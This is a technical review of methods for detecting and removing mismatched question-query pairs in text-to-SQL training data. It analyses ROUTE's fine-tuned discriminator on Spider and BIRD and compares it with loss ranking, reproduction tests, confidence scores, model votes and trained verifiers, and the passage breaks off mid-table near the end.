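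A missing comma can remove a column by accident. If the gold query begins `SELECT INHABITANTS_K, INCOME_K` and loses its comma, the database treats the second name as a new label for the first column. The query still runs but returns only the number of inhabitants. Step 3 could therefore turn a correct pair about another place into a negative example with the same fault as the gold query for identifier 239.

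### How the model can reject a pair it learned to accept

Qin and colleagues describe step 4 as standard SFT. They trained their text-to-SQL models for two epochs (passes through the data). If they did the same for the discriminator, its training included the prompt for identifier 239 twice, with "can" as the target. Step 5 gives the model the same prompt, and to reject the pair, the model has to write "cannot" instead of the "can" it was trained to produce.

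Qin and colleagues list this pair among the noisy pairs they identified, so the model apparently rejected it. The reason must lie in what the model learned from the other examples or in its initial training. As with the annotators' recurring errors, fine-tuning pushes the model toward the proportions in the data. Suppose it treats all queries that omit a requested column alike, and the data contain 50 gold queries of this kind and 150 manufactured ones. It then gives "cannot" a probability of 75% and rejects all 200, including the 50 it had as positive examples. If the numbers were reversed, it would accept all of them.

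The model may instead memorize that this prompt goes with "can", and more passes through the data make this more likely. Qin and colleagues had the discriminator judge the same pairs it had trained on, so their procedure depends on the model learning general patterns before it memorizes exceptions.

The discriminator rejected 898 of the 16,428 pairs, or 5.5%. Qin and colleagues don't give separate figures for Spider and BIRD. Each rejection comes with a proposed correction, but they deleted the pairs instead of correcting them. Unlike the repairs of Xie, Ye and colleagues, deletion loses the question along with the wrong query, but it cannot introduce a new error.

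### In what sense the model filters its own data

Qin and colleagues call the result "self-purification of the training data set", which fits in that the discriminator judges the same pairs its training examples came from. The discriminator and one of the final text-to-SQL models also both start from Llama3-8B.

The model that filters the pairs is separate from the final models, so none of them filtered its own training data. After filtering, Qin and colleagues went back to the original Llama3-8B and fine-tuned it on four tasks, one of which was writing queries. They also used the filtered data to train Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, which come from a different company than the filter model.

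In a side experiment, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on noise correction alone, which uses the same kinds of examples as the discriminator. The model largely lost the ability to do anything except judge and correct. When it had to write queries from scratch, its execution accuracy was 0.1% on Spider and 8.7% on BIRD, compared with 69.3% and 32.1% for the untuned model.

Qin and colleagues had the fine-tuned model review the queries that the untuned Llama3-8B wrote for the development sets. The model was much better at this task than it had been before fine-tuning.

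| Queries by untuned Llama3-8B | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Without review | 69.3% | 32.1% |
| After review by the untuned model | 72.1% | 38.1% |
| After review by the model tuned on noise correction | 78.9% | 49.3% |

Fine-tuning on manufactured mistakes therefore teaches a small model something that carries over to unfamiliar databases. But the figures do not measure how well a discriminator finds human annotators' errors, because the mistakes in the test came from a model, like the negative examples in training, and because the figures combine finding an error with fixing it.

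The final models are also trained on noise correction, with 10,000 examples drawn from the filtered pairs. They use it to check their own queries when answering questions.

### From mismatched captions to mismatched queries

*Learning with Noisy Correspondence for Cross-modal Matching* (Huang, Niu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "noisy correspondence" in research on matching images with text. Huang and colleagues studied mismatched pairs, such as a photo with the caption of a different one, whereas earlier work on noisy labels dealt mainly with wrong categories, such as a photo of a cat labeled "dog". Mismatched pairs are common in data from the web. In Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million captioned images, they make up an estimated 3% to 20% of the pairs.

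Three of the seven researchers behind *ROUTE*, Yang Qin, Dezhong Peng and Peng Hu, had already worked on noisy correspondence. The reading list *Awesome Noisy Correspondence* includes a 2022 paper on the subject that they wrote with one of Huang's co-authors.

Huang and colleagues relied on what they call the memorization effect: neural networks tend to learn simple, common patterns before they fit noisy examples. Early in training, a mismatched pair therefore tends to have a higher loss than a correct one. Their method first trains briefly on all the data and records the loss $\ell_i$ of each pair. It then fits two bell curves to these losses, one for clean pairs ($c$) and one for noisy pairs ($n$), and computes the probability that a pair is clean:

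$$w_i = \frac{\beta_c\,\phi(\ell_i \mid c)}{\beta_c\,\phi(\ell_i \mid c)+\beta_n\,\phi(\ell_i \mid n)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of pairs under each curve and $\phi$ is the curve's height at that loss. Suppose 80% of pairs are clean, the clean curve has a mean of 0.2, the noisy curve has a mean of 0.8, and both have a standard deviation of 0.2. A pair with a loss of 0.3 then has a 99% probability of being clean, and one with a loss of 0.7 has a 17% probability. Pairs below 50% go into the noisy set.

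The method keeps the noisy set and gives every pair a soft label between 0 and 1, based partly or wholly on the networks' own predictions. Training normally pushes an image's caption to score higher than other captions by a fixed margin, and a low soft label shrinks that margin. Doubtful pairs therefore have little influence on the model, but correct pairs in the noisy set can still contribute.

To test the method, Huang and colleagues shuffled some of the captions in Flickr30K, a carefully annotated set of photos. They measured how often the top-ranked caption for a photo was correct.

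| Training | No captions shuffled | 20% shuffled | 50% shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, all pairs | 75.2% | 62.8% | 36.9% |
| Standard model, shuffled pairs deleted | – | 72.8% | 69.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 77.3% | 75.0% | 72.9% |

When 20% of the captions were shuffled, deleting exactly the mismatched pairs recovered 10 of the 12.4 points lost to the noise. This is good evidence for filtering when the noise is random and the filter is perfect. Huang and colleagues' soft-label method did better still, but it also led by 2.1 points with no added noise, so part of its advantage probably comes from averaging two networks.

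Wrong SQL is harder to spot than a shuffled caption. Image-text researchers still create most of their test noise by shuffling captions, and a shuffled caption usually has nothing to do with its photo. *PCSR* (2025), for example, mismatches between 20% and 80% of the pairs. The gold query for identifier 239, by contrast, has the right table and filter and lacks only one column. Its loss could well be lower than that of a correct query in an unusual style, because the loss depends on a query's wording as well as its meaning. This may be why Qin and colleagues trained a model to give an explicit verdict instead of sorting pairs by loss.

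Queries also have an advantage over captions because a computer can run them. Comparing the results yields thousands of wrong queries that closely resemble right ones, with no human labeling. There is no equally simple way to produce captions that are almost right but known to be wrong. The discriminator has also already learned English and SQL in its initial training, whereas Huang and colleagues' networks learned to match photos with captions from the noisy pairs themselves.

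The automatic comparison can introduce errors known in the image-text literature as false negatives. *Learning with Dual-level Noisy Correspondence for Multi-modal Entity Alignment* (2025) distinguishes false negatives, which are related items marked as a mismatch, from false positives, which are unrelated items marked as a match. Spider and BIRD contain only supposed matches, so their noisy pairs are all false positives. Step 2 adds false negatives whenever a model answers correctly and the gold query is wrong.

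Huang and colleagues also trained two networks and had each one sort the data for the other, because a network that selects its own training data can accumulate errors. *Noisy Correspondence Learning with Self-Reinforcing Errors Mitigation* (2023) argues that later methods still reinforce their own errors. In *ROUTE*, one discriminator filters the data once, so its mistakes cannot build up over repeated rounds. However, no second model checks whether the discriminator learned a wrong pattern from the annotators.

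A second copy of Llama3-8B might not help much. *TSVC* (2025), another image-text method, observes that two networks with the same design differ mainly in their random starting values and so add little to each other. Two fine-tuned copies of Llama3-8B would differ even less because they would start from the same weights. A discriminator built on Qwen2-7B would be a more independent check, but it would still learn from the same gold queries.

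## Which wrong pairs the discriminator catches and which it misses

Qin and colleagues trained the discriminator to approve all 16,428 gold queries, then used it to reject some of them. If it had learned its training examples perfectly, it would have rejected none. The method can work only if training stops after the model has learned what right and wrong queries usually look like but before it has memorized the label for each one.

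### Common patterns before exceptions

Neural networks often learn the correct pattern before they memorize wrong labels. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the images in two datasets. The networks' accuracy on new images peaked before they had fit the training labels, then fell as they memorized the random ones. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 40% of the labels flipped. It at first put many of the mislabeled images in the correct class, but switched to the wrong labels with more training.

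Liu and colleagues explain this through the gradient, which determines how training changes the model. For one class of a simple linear classifier it is

$$\nabla L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\,(p_i - y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is an example, $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the class in question, and $y_i$ is 1 if the example is labeled with that class and 0 if it is not. Each example pulls on the model in proportion to the gap between prediction and label.

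For the discriminator, let $p$ be the probability of "can", with $y$ equal to 1 for "can" and 0 for "cannot", and take 100 training examples in which the query leaves out a requested column. Suppose 80 are manufactured errors labeled "cannot" and 20 are noisy gold queries labeled "can". If the model starts at $p = 0.5$, each example pulls with a strength of 0.5, so the total pull is 40 toward "cannot" and 10 toward "can". As $p$ falls, each of the 80 pulls less and each of the 20 pulls more, until the two sides balance at $p = 0.2$ with a total pull of 16 each. The model then rejects all 100 queries, including the 20 labeled "can".

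However, each of those 20 now contributes a gradient four times as large as each of the 80. The model can lower the loss further only by using details that distinguish the 20 prompts, such as the number 239. With enough further training, it memorizes them. Liu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier separating two clusters of points in many dimensions goes through both stages.

Similar evidence comes from fine-tuned language models. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) trained BERT, an early language model, to find names in text after randomly changing some of the labels. BERT learned the general patterns quickly, then plateaued for several epochs before memorizing the wrong labels. During the plateau, 30% noise reduced its performance by only 0.9%, and grouping the examples by loss identified most of the wrong labels.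 The same network had no plateau when it started from random weights.

The discriminator may have memorized some wrong pairs even though it trained for only two epochs. BERT learned nothing new in its third and fourth epochs, but Llama3-8B is about 70 times as large as the version of BERT in these experiments, and *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that larger models fit noisy training data sooner. In its arithmetic tasks, models memorized the wrong labels faster than the right ones, especially when wrong labels were rare.

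Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, observed the opposite order on a similar task. They trained small models on four-digit addition with 5% of the sums wrong. After 4,000 steps, the models gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabeled problems, and began to memorize the wrong answers only after 5,000. Du and colleagues note that generalization does not always come first. The number of epochs alone therefore doesn't show how much the discriminator had memorized.

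The discriminator saw each wrong gold query more often than the two epochs of training suggest, because every negative example ends with the gold query as its correction. If Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B both got a question wrong and step 3 damaged its gold query once, the discriminator saw the gold query presented as correct four times per epoch, once in the positive example and three times as a correction.

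*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning methods with few adjustable parameters resist label noise better than full fine-tuning, because they have less capacity to memorize. Qin and colleagues do not say which type of fine-tuning they used.

### Repeated errors and reversed labels

Early learning helps the discriminator catch random errors, which have no pattern to learn, but not mistakes that annotators repeat, because those form a common pattern. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) reports confirmed errors in 166 pairs from BIRD's development set, and the corrections to 71 of them changed a `LIMIT` or a `DISTINCT`. If the gold queries in the training set regularly omit `DISTINCT` where it belongs, the discriminator learns early to accept such queries.

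The reversed labels from step 2 can make this worse. When a gold query wrongly omits `DISTINCT` and Llama3-8B correctly includes it, the query without `DISTINCT` is labeled right and the one with it wrong. After training on many such examples, the discriminator could learn to treat a correct `DISTINCT` as an error. It would then keep noisy pairs and might also reject correct ones.

If Llama3-8B correctly answers a fifth of the BIRD questions whose gold queries are wrong, about 15% of its negative examples from BIRD have reversed labels. A stronger model would produce a larger share of reversed labels, since it answers more of the questions correctly and disagrees less often with correct gold queries. Zhou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 200 random pairs from BIRD's development set. By their figures, it failed to match the gold result on 66 pairs, and the gold query or another part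 of the pair was wrong in 51 of those. The model's own query may also have been wrong in some of the 51, so up to 77% of the negative examples from such a model could have reversed labels. Using small, error-prone models to write the wrong queries therefore had the advantage of a smaller share of reversed labels.

Some errors would probably escape the discriminator even with perfect labels. Zhou and colleagues' system has four leading models write queries, runs them on the database and combines the evidence. It found 127 of 134 pairs with incorrect SQL, but only 4 of 7 in which tables contradicted one another and 6 of 8 that relied on a false assumption about the data. The last two groups are small, but the system may miss these errors because the data mislead all four models in the same way, so their queries agree with the gold query. The discriminator in *ROUTE* is a single small model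 that sees a few sample rows and no results, so it should do best on mismatches visible in the wording of the question and the query.

### What 898 deletions can achieve

The precision of a filter is the share of removed pairs that were truly noisy, and its recall is the share of truly noisy pairs that it removed. Qin and colleagues report neither, but the small share of pairs they removed, 5.5%, limits how high the recall can be. If $n$ is the share of noisy pairs before filtering and $P$ is the precision, then

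$$\text{recall} = \frac{898\,P}{16{,}428\,n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{noise left} = \frac{16{,}428\,n - 898\,P}{15{,}530}$$

The noise rates and precisions in this table are assumptions, not measurements:

| Noise before filtering | Precision | Recall | Noise after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 55% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 100% | 27% | 15.4% |
| 20% | 80% | 22% | 16.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 14% | 18.3% |
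| 30% | 100% | 18% | 26.0% |
| 30% | 80% | 15% | 27.1% |

With 20% noise, even a filter that never removed a correct pair would miss almost three quarters of the noisy ones. A filter with 80% precision would remove about 718 noisy pairs and 180 correct ones, and leave about 2,570 noisy pairs. Deleting pairs at random has a precision equal to the noise rate and leaves the share of noise unchanged, so every row in the table improves on chance, though most of the improvements are small.

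The true noise rate may be higher than 30%. Zhou and colleagues estimate error rates of about 39% for BIRD's development set before its November 2025 update and 27% for Spider's. If the training sets had similar error rates, about 5,600 of the 16,428 pairs would be noisy and recall could not exceed 16%. A more lenient definition of an error would lower the noise rate and raise the limit on recall. But recall could reach 100% only if at most 5.5% of the pairs were noisy, far below the rates the expert audits found.

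The discriminator may have deleted few pairs because it had memorized many of the pairs it approved, because it had learned the annotators' habits, or because it can't recognize most errors. Checking 100 random pairs from the 898 deleted pairs by hand would give the precision to within about 10 percentage points, and checking a similar sample of the pairs it kept would show how much noise remained.

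### The ten published examples

Qin and colleagues print ten rejected pairs as identified noise, five from each dataset, each with a corrected query. These pairs are the only direct evidence about the discriminator's precision.

| Dataset | Question asks for | Gold query returns | Correction returns | Is the gold query wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | Each user's number of followers | One total for all users | A count and a name for each user | Yes |
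| Spider | The number of followers for each user | A count for each user, without saying whose | The counts with user IDs | Debatable |
| Spider | The party with the most representatives | The party | The party and its number of representatives | No, apart from ties |
| Spider | The number of kids in rooms reserved by "ROY SWEAZ" | A separate number for each reservation by "ROY SWEAZY" | The total for "ROY SWEAZ" | Probably |
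| Spider | The name and opening year of the manufacturer with the most shops | The year and the name | The name and the year | No, apart from ties |
| BIRD | The inhabitants and income of place 239 | The inhabitants | Both | Yes |
| BIRD | The places with above-average income | The average income | The IDs of those places | Yes |
| BIRD | The average length of rivers flowing into the Donau | The full record of the Donau | The length of the Donau | Yes |
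| BIRD | The classes for the "very large bike" attribute | The class of "very large" | The class of "very large bike" | Depends on the stored value |
| BIRD | The Shakespeare work with a certain character, number 324 | Works with a matching chapter number 324 | Works with a matching character number 324 | Yes |

Five of the gold queries are clearly wrong. A sixth, about the kids, is probably wrong because it doesn't add up the numbers if the guest made several reservations. The discriminator can evidently detect a query that answers a different question from the one asked, even when it was trained on that query as a positive example.

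Two of the Spider gold queries answer their questions. The gold query for the question about representatives returns the party, which is all that was requested. The correction adds an unrequested count, which Qu and colleagues would classify as attribute overanalysis, a form of hallucination. For the question about the manufacturer, the correction returns the same two values as the gold query in a different order. Both gold queries ignore ties, which Zhu and Choi would count as an error, but so do both corrections.

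Some of the other corrections are doubtful too. The question about the Donau concerns the rivers that flow into it, but the corrected query computes the length of the Donau itself. The corrected query about the kids searches for "SWEAZ", the spelling in the question. If the annotator copied "SWEAZY" from the database, the corrected query finds no reservations.

Qin and colleagues don't say whether they wrote the corrections themselves or took them from the discriminator, which produces one with every rejection. If the discriminator wrote the one about the Donau, it correctly rejected the pair but misunderstood the question. Human experts also make mistakes in this work. In Zhu and Choi's project, 16.2% of first-round corrections failed a second expert's check.

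Between five and eight of the ten pairs are noisy, depending on how the doubtful cases are counted. The filter's precision across all 898 is probably lower than in these ten, because Qin and colleagues mainly chose examples with "obvious semantic inconsistencies". That selection also makes it hard to tell what the filter misses. None of the ten corrections adds a `DISTINCT`, handles a tie or excludes missing data. This would fit the expected blind spots, but such errors are also less obvious to a reader, so they were less likely to be chosen as examples.

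### Why correct but difficult pairs are at risk

The way the procedure creates negative examples could lead the discriminator to associate hard questions with wrong queries. Suppose Qin and colleagues kept every wrong query from step 2 and added one damaged query per question. An easy question that both models answer correctly then has one example labeled "can" and one labeled "cannot", while a hard question that both get wrong has one "can" and three "cannot".

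If the discriminator can't distinguish correct complicated queries from wrong ones, it can still lower its loss by giving "cannot" a probability of 75% for every hard question. It then rejects the correct gold queries along with the wrong ones. Qin and colleagues don't report how many negative examples they used per question. If they used exactly one, there would be no imbalance between negative and positive examples.

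Unusual queries face a related risk. In one of Tänzer and colleagues' datasets, BERT needed about 25 examples of a rare type of name before it predicted that type at all, and in another it needed almost 50. Zhu and Choi report an average of 0.0012 window functions per query in BIRD's training set, or about 11 in total. (A window function computes a value, such as a rank or running total, from a group of related rows.) The comparison with BERT is loose because Llama3-8B's initial training included many more window functions, but fine-tuning gives it very few examples of correct queries that use them.

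Hard examples can look mislabeled even when their labels are correct. Arpit and colleagues trained an image classifier for one epoch from 100 different starting points and found that it consistently misclassified some correctly labeled images. A filter that relied on the network's predictions at that stage would discard those images. Liu and colleagues raise the same problem with methods that keep only low-loss examples, which tend to be easy ones that the model has nearly learned. The model learns slowly from them, and the data these methods keep may be too narrow for it to do well on new examples.

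When Qin and colleagues interpret their results on BIRD, they refer to "hard/noisy samples" as a single group that keeps the model from learning easy ones. A filter should remove the noisy pairs, because their targets are wrong, but keep the hard, correct pairs, because they are examples of the kind of query that a small model most often gets wrong.

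## Other ways a model can filter its own training data

The discriminator in *ROUTE* learns from thousands of deliberately created errors. Most other filters skip this training and use an output that a model produces anyway, such as a probability, an answer or a rating. Each type of output leads to a different filtering rule with different drawbacks.

| Filter | Keeps a pair if | Cost |
|---|---|---|
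| Loss ranking | The model gives the gold query a high enough probability | One pass over each pair |
| Reproduction test | A model fine-tuned on unfiltered pairs can produce the same answer | One extra fine-tuning run, then several attempts per pair |
| Confidence score | The model's own answers match the target, and the model rates the target as good | Several answers and a rating per pair |
| Agreement check | The target matches answers that the model gives under different prompts | At least two answers per pair, one with long reasoning |
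| Outside vote | Several other models find the question and query consistent | One judgment per pair from each model |
| Trained verifier | A separate model scores the pair above a threshold | Building a training set and fine-tuning once, then one cheap pass per pair |

Researchers have tested several of these filters only on reading comprehension, multiple-choice questions or images, so their results may not carry over to SQL.

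### Loss ranking

Huang and colleagues separated matched from mismatched captions by their loss. For a gold query $y_i$ of $T_i$ tokens, the equivalent quantity is

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,1:t-1},x_i)$$

and the filter drops the pairs with the highest $\ell_i$. Many papers use perplexity, which is $e^{\ell_i}$ and gives the same ranking. This is the cheapest filter, because the model only has to read each pair and doesn't write anything.

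Its weakness is that a query can surprise the model without being wrong. Take the pair about identifier 239 and count its gold query as eight tokens. If the model gives the wrong token, `FROM`, a probability of 0.2 and each of the others 0.95, the average loss is 0.25. Now take a correct pair that asks for a ranking of places by income:

```sql
SELECT GEOID, RANK() OVER (ORDER BY INCOME_K DESC) FROM Demog
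```

This query has 15 tokens and uses a window function. A model trained on few window functions assigns more probability to an ordinary sort, so it might give the comma and `RANK` a probability of only 0.1 each. Even with 0.95 for every other token, the average loss is 0.35. Ranking by loss would drop the correct pair before the wrong one.

Averaging also hides mistakes in long queries. If a 40-token gold query has one wrong token with a probability of 0.2 and every other token has a probability of 0.95, the average loss rises only to 0.09. Summing the losses instead would penalize long queries. A correct 40-token query with a probability of 0.95 for every token has a total loss of 2.05, slightly more than the 1.97 of the pair about identifier 239.

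In image classification, *Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (2021) found that networks learn common classes before rare ones and tend to misclassify rare examples as common ones, so a high loss on a rare example is weak evidence that its label is wrong. *Late Stopping* (2023) ranked 45,000 images, 27,000 of them correctly labeled, and found that how long the network took to learn each image separated correct from incorrect labels better than loss did.

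*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) supports loss ranking in theory. It proves that correct examples have smaller losses than incorrect ones with the same label, assuming that the model is close enough to the ideal one and that the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. BIRD's recurring errors can violate the second assumption. If most gold queries omit a `DISTINCT` that they need, the few that include it have the higher loss.

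The same work recommends comparing losses only within a class. It also recommends averaging each example's loss over all of training, because the loss fluctuates between epochs. Gold queries have no classes, but a filter could compare queries with similar structures. That would not help much with window functions, since BIRD's training set has only about 11 of them.

Losing all 11 would barely change the filter's overall accuracy, but it would leave the model with no examples of window functions. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that a minority class can disappear from filtered data this way, so it judges filters by the performance of the model trained on the remaining data. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) gives another chance to examples that its method has rarely selected, because correct examples with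 large losses help a model generalize.

A graded verdict is an alternative that takes about as little work. *Corrupted but Not Broken* (2025) fine-tuned models for images and text on data with up to 50% corruption, then used them to score 100,000 samples, half of them corrupted. One score was the perplexity of the stored response. For the other, the researchers asked the model whether the sample was corrupted and measured the perplexity of "No". They conclude that models fine-tuned on corrupted data can still identify corrupted samples. The second score is a graded version of the verdict in *ROUTE* and doesn't require manufactured mistakes.

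### Reproduction tests

A stricter filter makes the model answer the question itself. Lupidi, Gemmell and colleagues (2024), in *Source2Synth*, applied this test to synthetic pairs about tables from WikiSQL, a dataset of questions that each concern a single table. A language model picked out a fact from each table and wrote an SQL query and a question about it. Lupidi and colleagues then divided the pairs into two halves, fine-tuned a 16-billion-parameter model on the first half, and had it answer the questions in the second. If $V_i$ is the stored answer and $\hat V_i^{(j)}$ the model's answer on attempt $j$, the rule is

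$$\text{keep pair } i \text{ if } \hat V_i^{(j)} = V_i \text{ for at least one } j \in \{1,2,3\}$$

Unlike the discriminator in *ROUTE*, the fine-tuned model cannot have memorized the pairs it judges. But both halves come from the same generator, so if the generator repeats a mistake, the model can learn it from the first half and then accept pairs with the same mistake in the second.

The test kept only 27% of the table pairs. In a parallel experiment with questions that require combining two Wikipedia articles, the curation step kept about 87%. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ on each attempt, the test keeps a correct pair with probability $1-(1-p)^3$, which is 27% when $p$ is 0.1. Yao and colleagues allowed ten attempts in their version of the test, which would raise this to 65%. More attempts also let more wrong pairs through. If the model makes the same mistake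 as the gold query on 5% of attempts, the wrong pair survives 14% of the time with three attempts and 40% with ten.

Lupidi and colleagues report that their method improved performance over fine-tuned baselines by 25.5% on WikiSQL, a dataset of questions about tables, and by 22.6% on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that each draw on two articles. The table baseline they describe was fine-tuned on unfiltered synthetic pairs, which suggests that the filter itself helped. But the discarded 73% were not necessarily wrong, because a small set of easy, clean pairs could also have produced the gain.

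Failure to reproduce a pair is weak evidence against it for another reason. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) studies examples that models fail to reproduce even after fine-tuning on them. If a model can fail on a pair it was trained on, its failure on an unseen pair is even weaker evidence that the gold query is wrong.

### Confidence scores and corrections

Chen and Mueller (2024), in *Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning*, proposed CLEAR, an early filter based on a model's confidence. The model, before any fine-tuning, writes several answers to each prompt. A second step measures how well these answers agree in meaning with the stored target, and the model also rates the target directly. The two measures combine into a confidence $c_i$, and the filter keeps

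$$F = \{(x_i,y_i) \mid c_i > \gamma\}$$

Chen and Mueller set $\gamma$ to the median, so the filter always discards half of the data. They then fine-tuned the model on the remaining half and used it to generate new answers to all the prompts. They replaced a stored answer with the new one if the original model rated the new one better with a confidence above 0.8.

They tested CLEAR on three datasets after corrupting 20% of the training examples. In SQuAD-N and DROP-N, which contain reading-comprehension questions, they replaced answers with random sentences from the passage. In Email-N, where the model has to categorize emails, they swapped responses between emails. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-2 7B and GPT-3.5, both now long outdated.

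| Model | Training data | SQuAD-N | Email-N | DROP-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | All | 49.9% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | Filtered half | 59.9% | 49.7% | 47.4% |
| Llama-2 7B | Filtered and corrected | 71.4% | 52.3% | 50.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | All | 64.5% | 43.0% | 56.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Random half | 62.9% | 43.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Filtered half | 81.5% | 46.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Filtered and corrected | 81.9% | 56.3% | 73.0% |

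Filtering alone slightly lowered Llama-2's accuracy on Email-N, although Chen and Mueller describe the improvement as consistent. Llama-2 gets only 3.5% on that task without fine-tuning or examples, so it had little basis for judging the stored responses.

The random half is a useful control that most papers on filtering lack. Deleting examples at random leaves the share of noise unchanged, yet on DROP-N it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 8.4 points, more than half of the 14.9 points gained with the filtered half. Something other than noise removal must explain that part of the gain, perhaps less memorization with less data or ordinary variation between training runs. On SQuAD-N, the random half did slightly worse than the full data, so the 17-point gain there came from the filtering.

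The filter also wastes data. Chen and Mueller corrupted 20% of the examples and the filter discarded 50%, so at least 60% of the discarded examples were uncorrupted. Correcting examples recovers some of them, but the results depend heavily on which model writes the corrections. The model trained on emails corrected by GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning had an accuracy of 6%, compared with 56.3% when the fine-tuned version wrote the corrections.

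### Agreement between a model's own answers

*RobustFT* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compares three answers for each example: the stored target, the untuned model's direct answer, and the same model's answer after repeated rounds of reasoning and reflection. A checker marks the example as clean if the answers are consistent and as possibly noisy if they are not.

Their method tries to repair the doubtful examples rather than delete them. It finds the most similar clean examples, shows them to the model, and asks it to answer again. A language model then reviews this answer and the earlier reasoned one, and combines them into a new target. The method keeps the half of the new targets with the lowest entropy (here, the average negative log-probability of the model's answer), which are the ones the model is more confident in.

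Luo, Luo and colleagues added noise to 30%, 50% or 70% of the training examples in five datasets: general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC), biomedical questions (PubMedQA), reading comprehension with arithmetic (DROP) and the tone of financial news (FPB). Their results for Llama-3.1 8B are below, in order of increasing noise.

| Dataset | Untuned model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Their method |
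|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 59.5 / 47.5 / 37.3 | 68.2 / 68.0 / 67.6 |
| ARC | 82.7 | 70.7 / 61.7 / 47.5 | 84.9 / 84.7 / 84.1 |
| PubMedQA | 72.0 | 66.4 / 36.7 / 32.8 | 75.8 / 75.6 / 75.0 |
| DROP | 87.2 | 85.3 / 78.6 / 66.4 | 90.3 / 88.5 / 87.9 |
| FPB | 75.5 | 79.7 / 58.4 / 34.9 | 84.4 / 80.5 / 76.2 |

The method beats ordinary fine-tuning by a very large margin, but at 70% noise it beats the untuned model by only 0.7 to 3 points. (Another table in the paper gives 73.2 for FPB, which would put the method below the untuned model.) Most of the benefit therefore comes from preventing the noisy data from damaging what the model already knew. When Luo, Luo and colleagues removed the checker, accuracy on MMLU fell to about 65% at every noise level, almost the same as the untuned model's.

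They also tested a simpler method, SelfSelect, in which the model picks the examples to train on. In their results, it beat ordinary fine-tuning in 9 of the 15 combinations of dataset and noise level, tied in one and lost in five. They nevertheless say that it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and conclude that language models cannot identify noise effectively without a specialized procedure.

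An agreement check would work poorly on BIRD. The untuned model in these experiments answered 65% to 87% of the questions correctly, so it often agreed with the target, but Llama3-8B matches the gold result on only 32.1% of BIRD's development questions. If the training questions are about as hard and all three answers had to agree, the check would mark at most about a third of the pairs as clean. The model would then rewrite the gold queries for the rest, which are the questions it is worst at answering.

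One model produces all the answers. Luo, Luo and colleagues present this as an advantage because the method needs no outside help, but a misconception in that model can affect the direct answer, the reasoned answer and the review.

### Votes by outside models

Using several different models reduces this risk. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011), which first appeared in 1999, compared two ways to combine the outputs of several classifiers. Consensus filters delete an example only if every classifier flags it, so they rarely discard good data but keep more bad data. Majority filters make the two kinds of error at more similar rates.

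Suppose three models each reject a wrong pair 70% of the time and a correct pair 10% of the time. How much a vote helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

| Rule | Wrong pairs removed | Correct pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 70% | 10% |
| Majority, independent mistakes | 78% | 2.8% |
| Consensus, independent mistakes | 34% | 0.1% |
| Either rule, identical mistakes | 70% | 10% |

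Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIUS-SQL*, used a vote to clean the BIRD and Spider training sets. They first dropped gold queries that failed, timed out or returned nothing. Then DeepSeek-v3, GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B checked each remaining pair for consistency, including the choice of tables and columns, the joins and the conditions. These models come from different companies, and none had been fine-tuned for this check on the pairs it judged. They may still have seen BIRD and Spider in their initial training, since both datasets are public.

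After cleaning, 4,726 of BIRD's 9,428 pairs and 1,972 of Spider's 7,000 or more remained, apart from 500 examples set aside for validation. *ROUTE* removed only 5.5% of the same two datasets. However, the number of pairs removed is a poor guide to the amount of noise. Spider lost a larger share than BIRD, although audits of the development sets suggest that it is cleaner. Some of the removed pairs may have been easy rather than noisy, because Luo, Xie and colleagues also removed questions that a baseline model always answered correctly, and Spider has more easy questions.

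They did not test the vote separately. In a trial with a 7-billion-parameter model, their full data recipe raised the peak validation score by 1.8 points on BIRD and 0.5 on Spider. They trained with reinforcement learning, which can go faster without questions that are too easy, even if every gold query is correct.

In *SQuaD-SQL*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o both to write about 50,000 question-query pairs and to score them. They kept a pair if it scored above a threshold and its query parsed correctly and returned a non-empty result. If GPT-4o writes a wrong query because it misinterprets a column, it will probably misinterpret the column again when it scores the query.

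### Separately trained verifiers

*Q-NL Verifier* (Schwabe, Siebel and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model only to judge whether a question matches a query. The queries are in SPARQL, a language for databases that store facts as a network of linked entities. GPT-4o translated each query into a question as a positive example, then wrote a very similar question with a different meaning as a negative example. The similarity makes the negatives hard to spot. With random questions as negatives, the verifier could succeed just by checking whether the names match.

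The verifier is trained on examples similar to those in *ROUTE*, but it outputs a score between 0 and 1 and is built on ModernBERT, a small model that doesn't generate text. The version that worked best takes the question and query together as input.

For 300 queries, Schwabe and colleagues manually checked questions from four language models and human-written questions from the LC-QuAD 2.0 dataset. They then kept only the question-query pairs that scored at least 0.6.

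| Source of the questions | Correct before filtering | Correct after filtering | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-QuAD 2.0 (human-written) | 60% | 81% | 43% |
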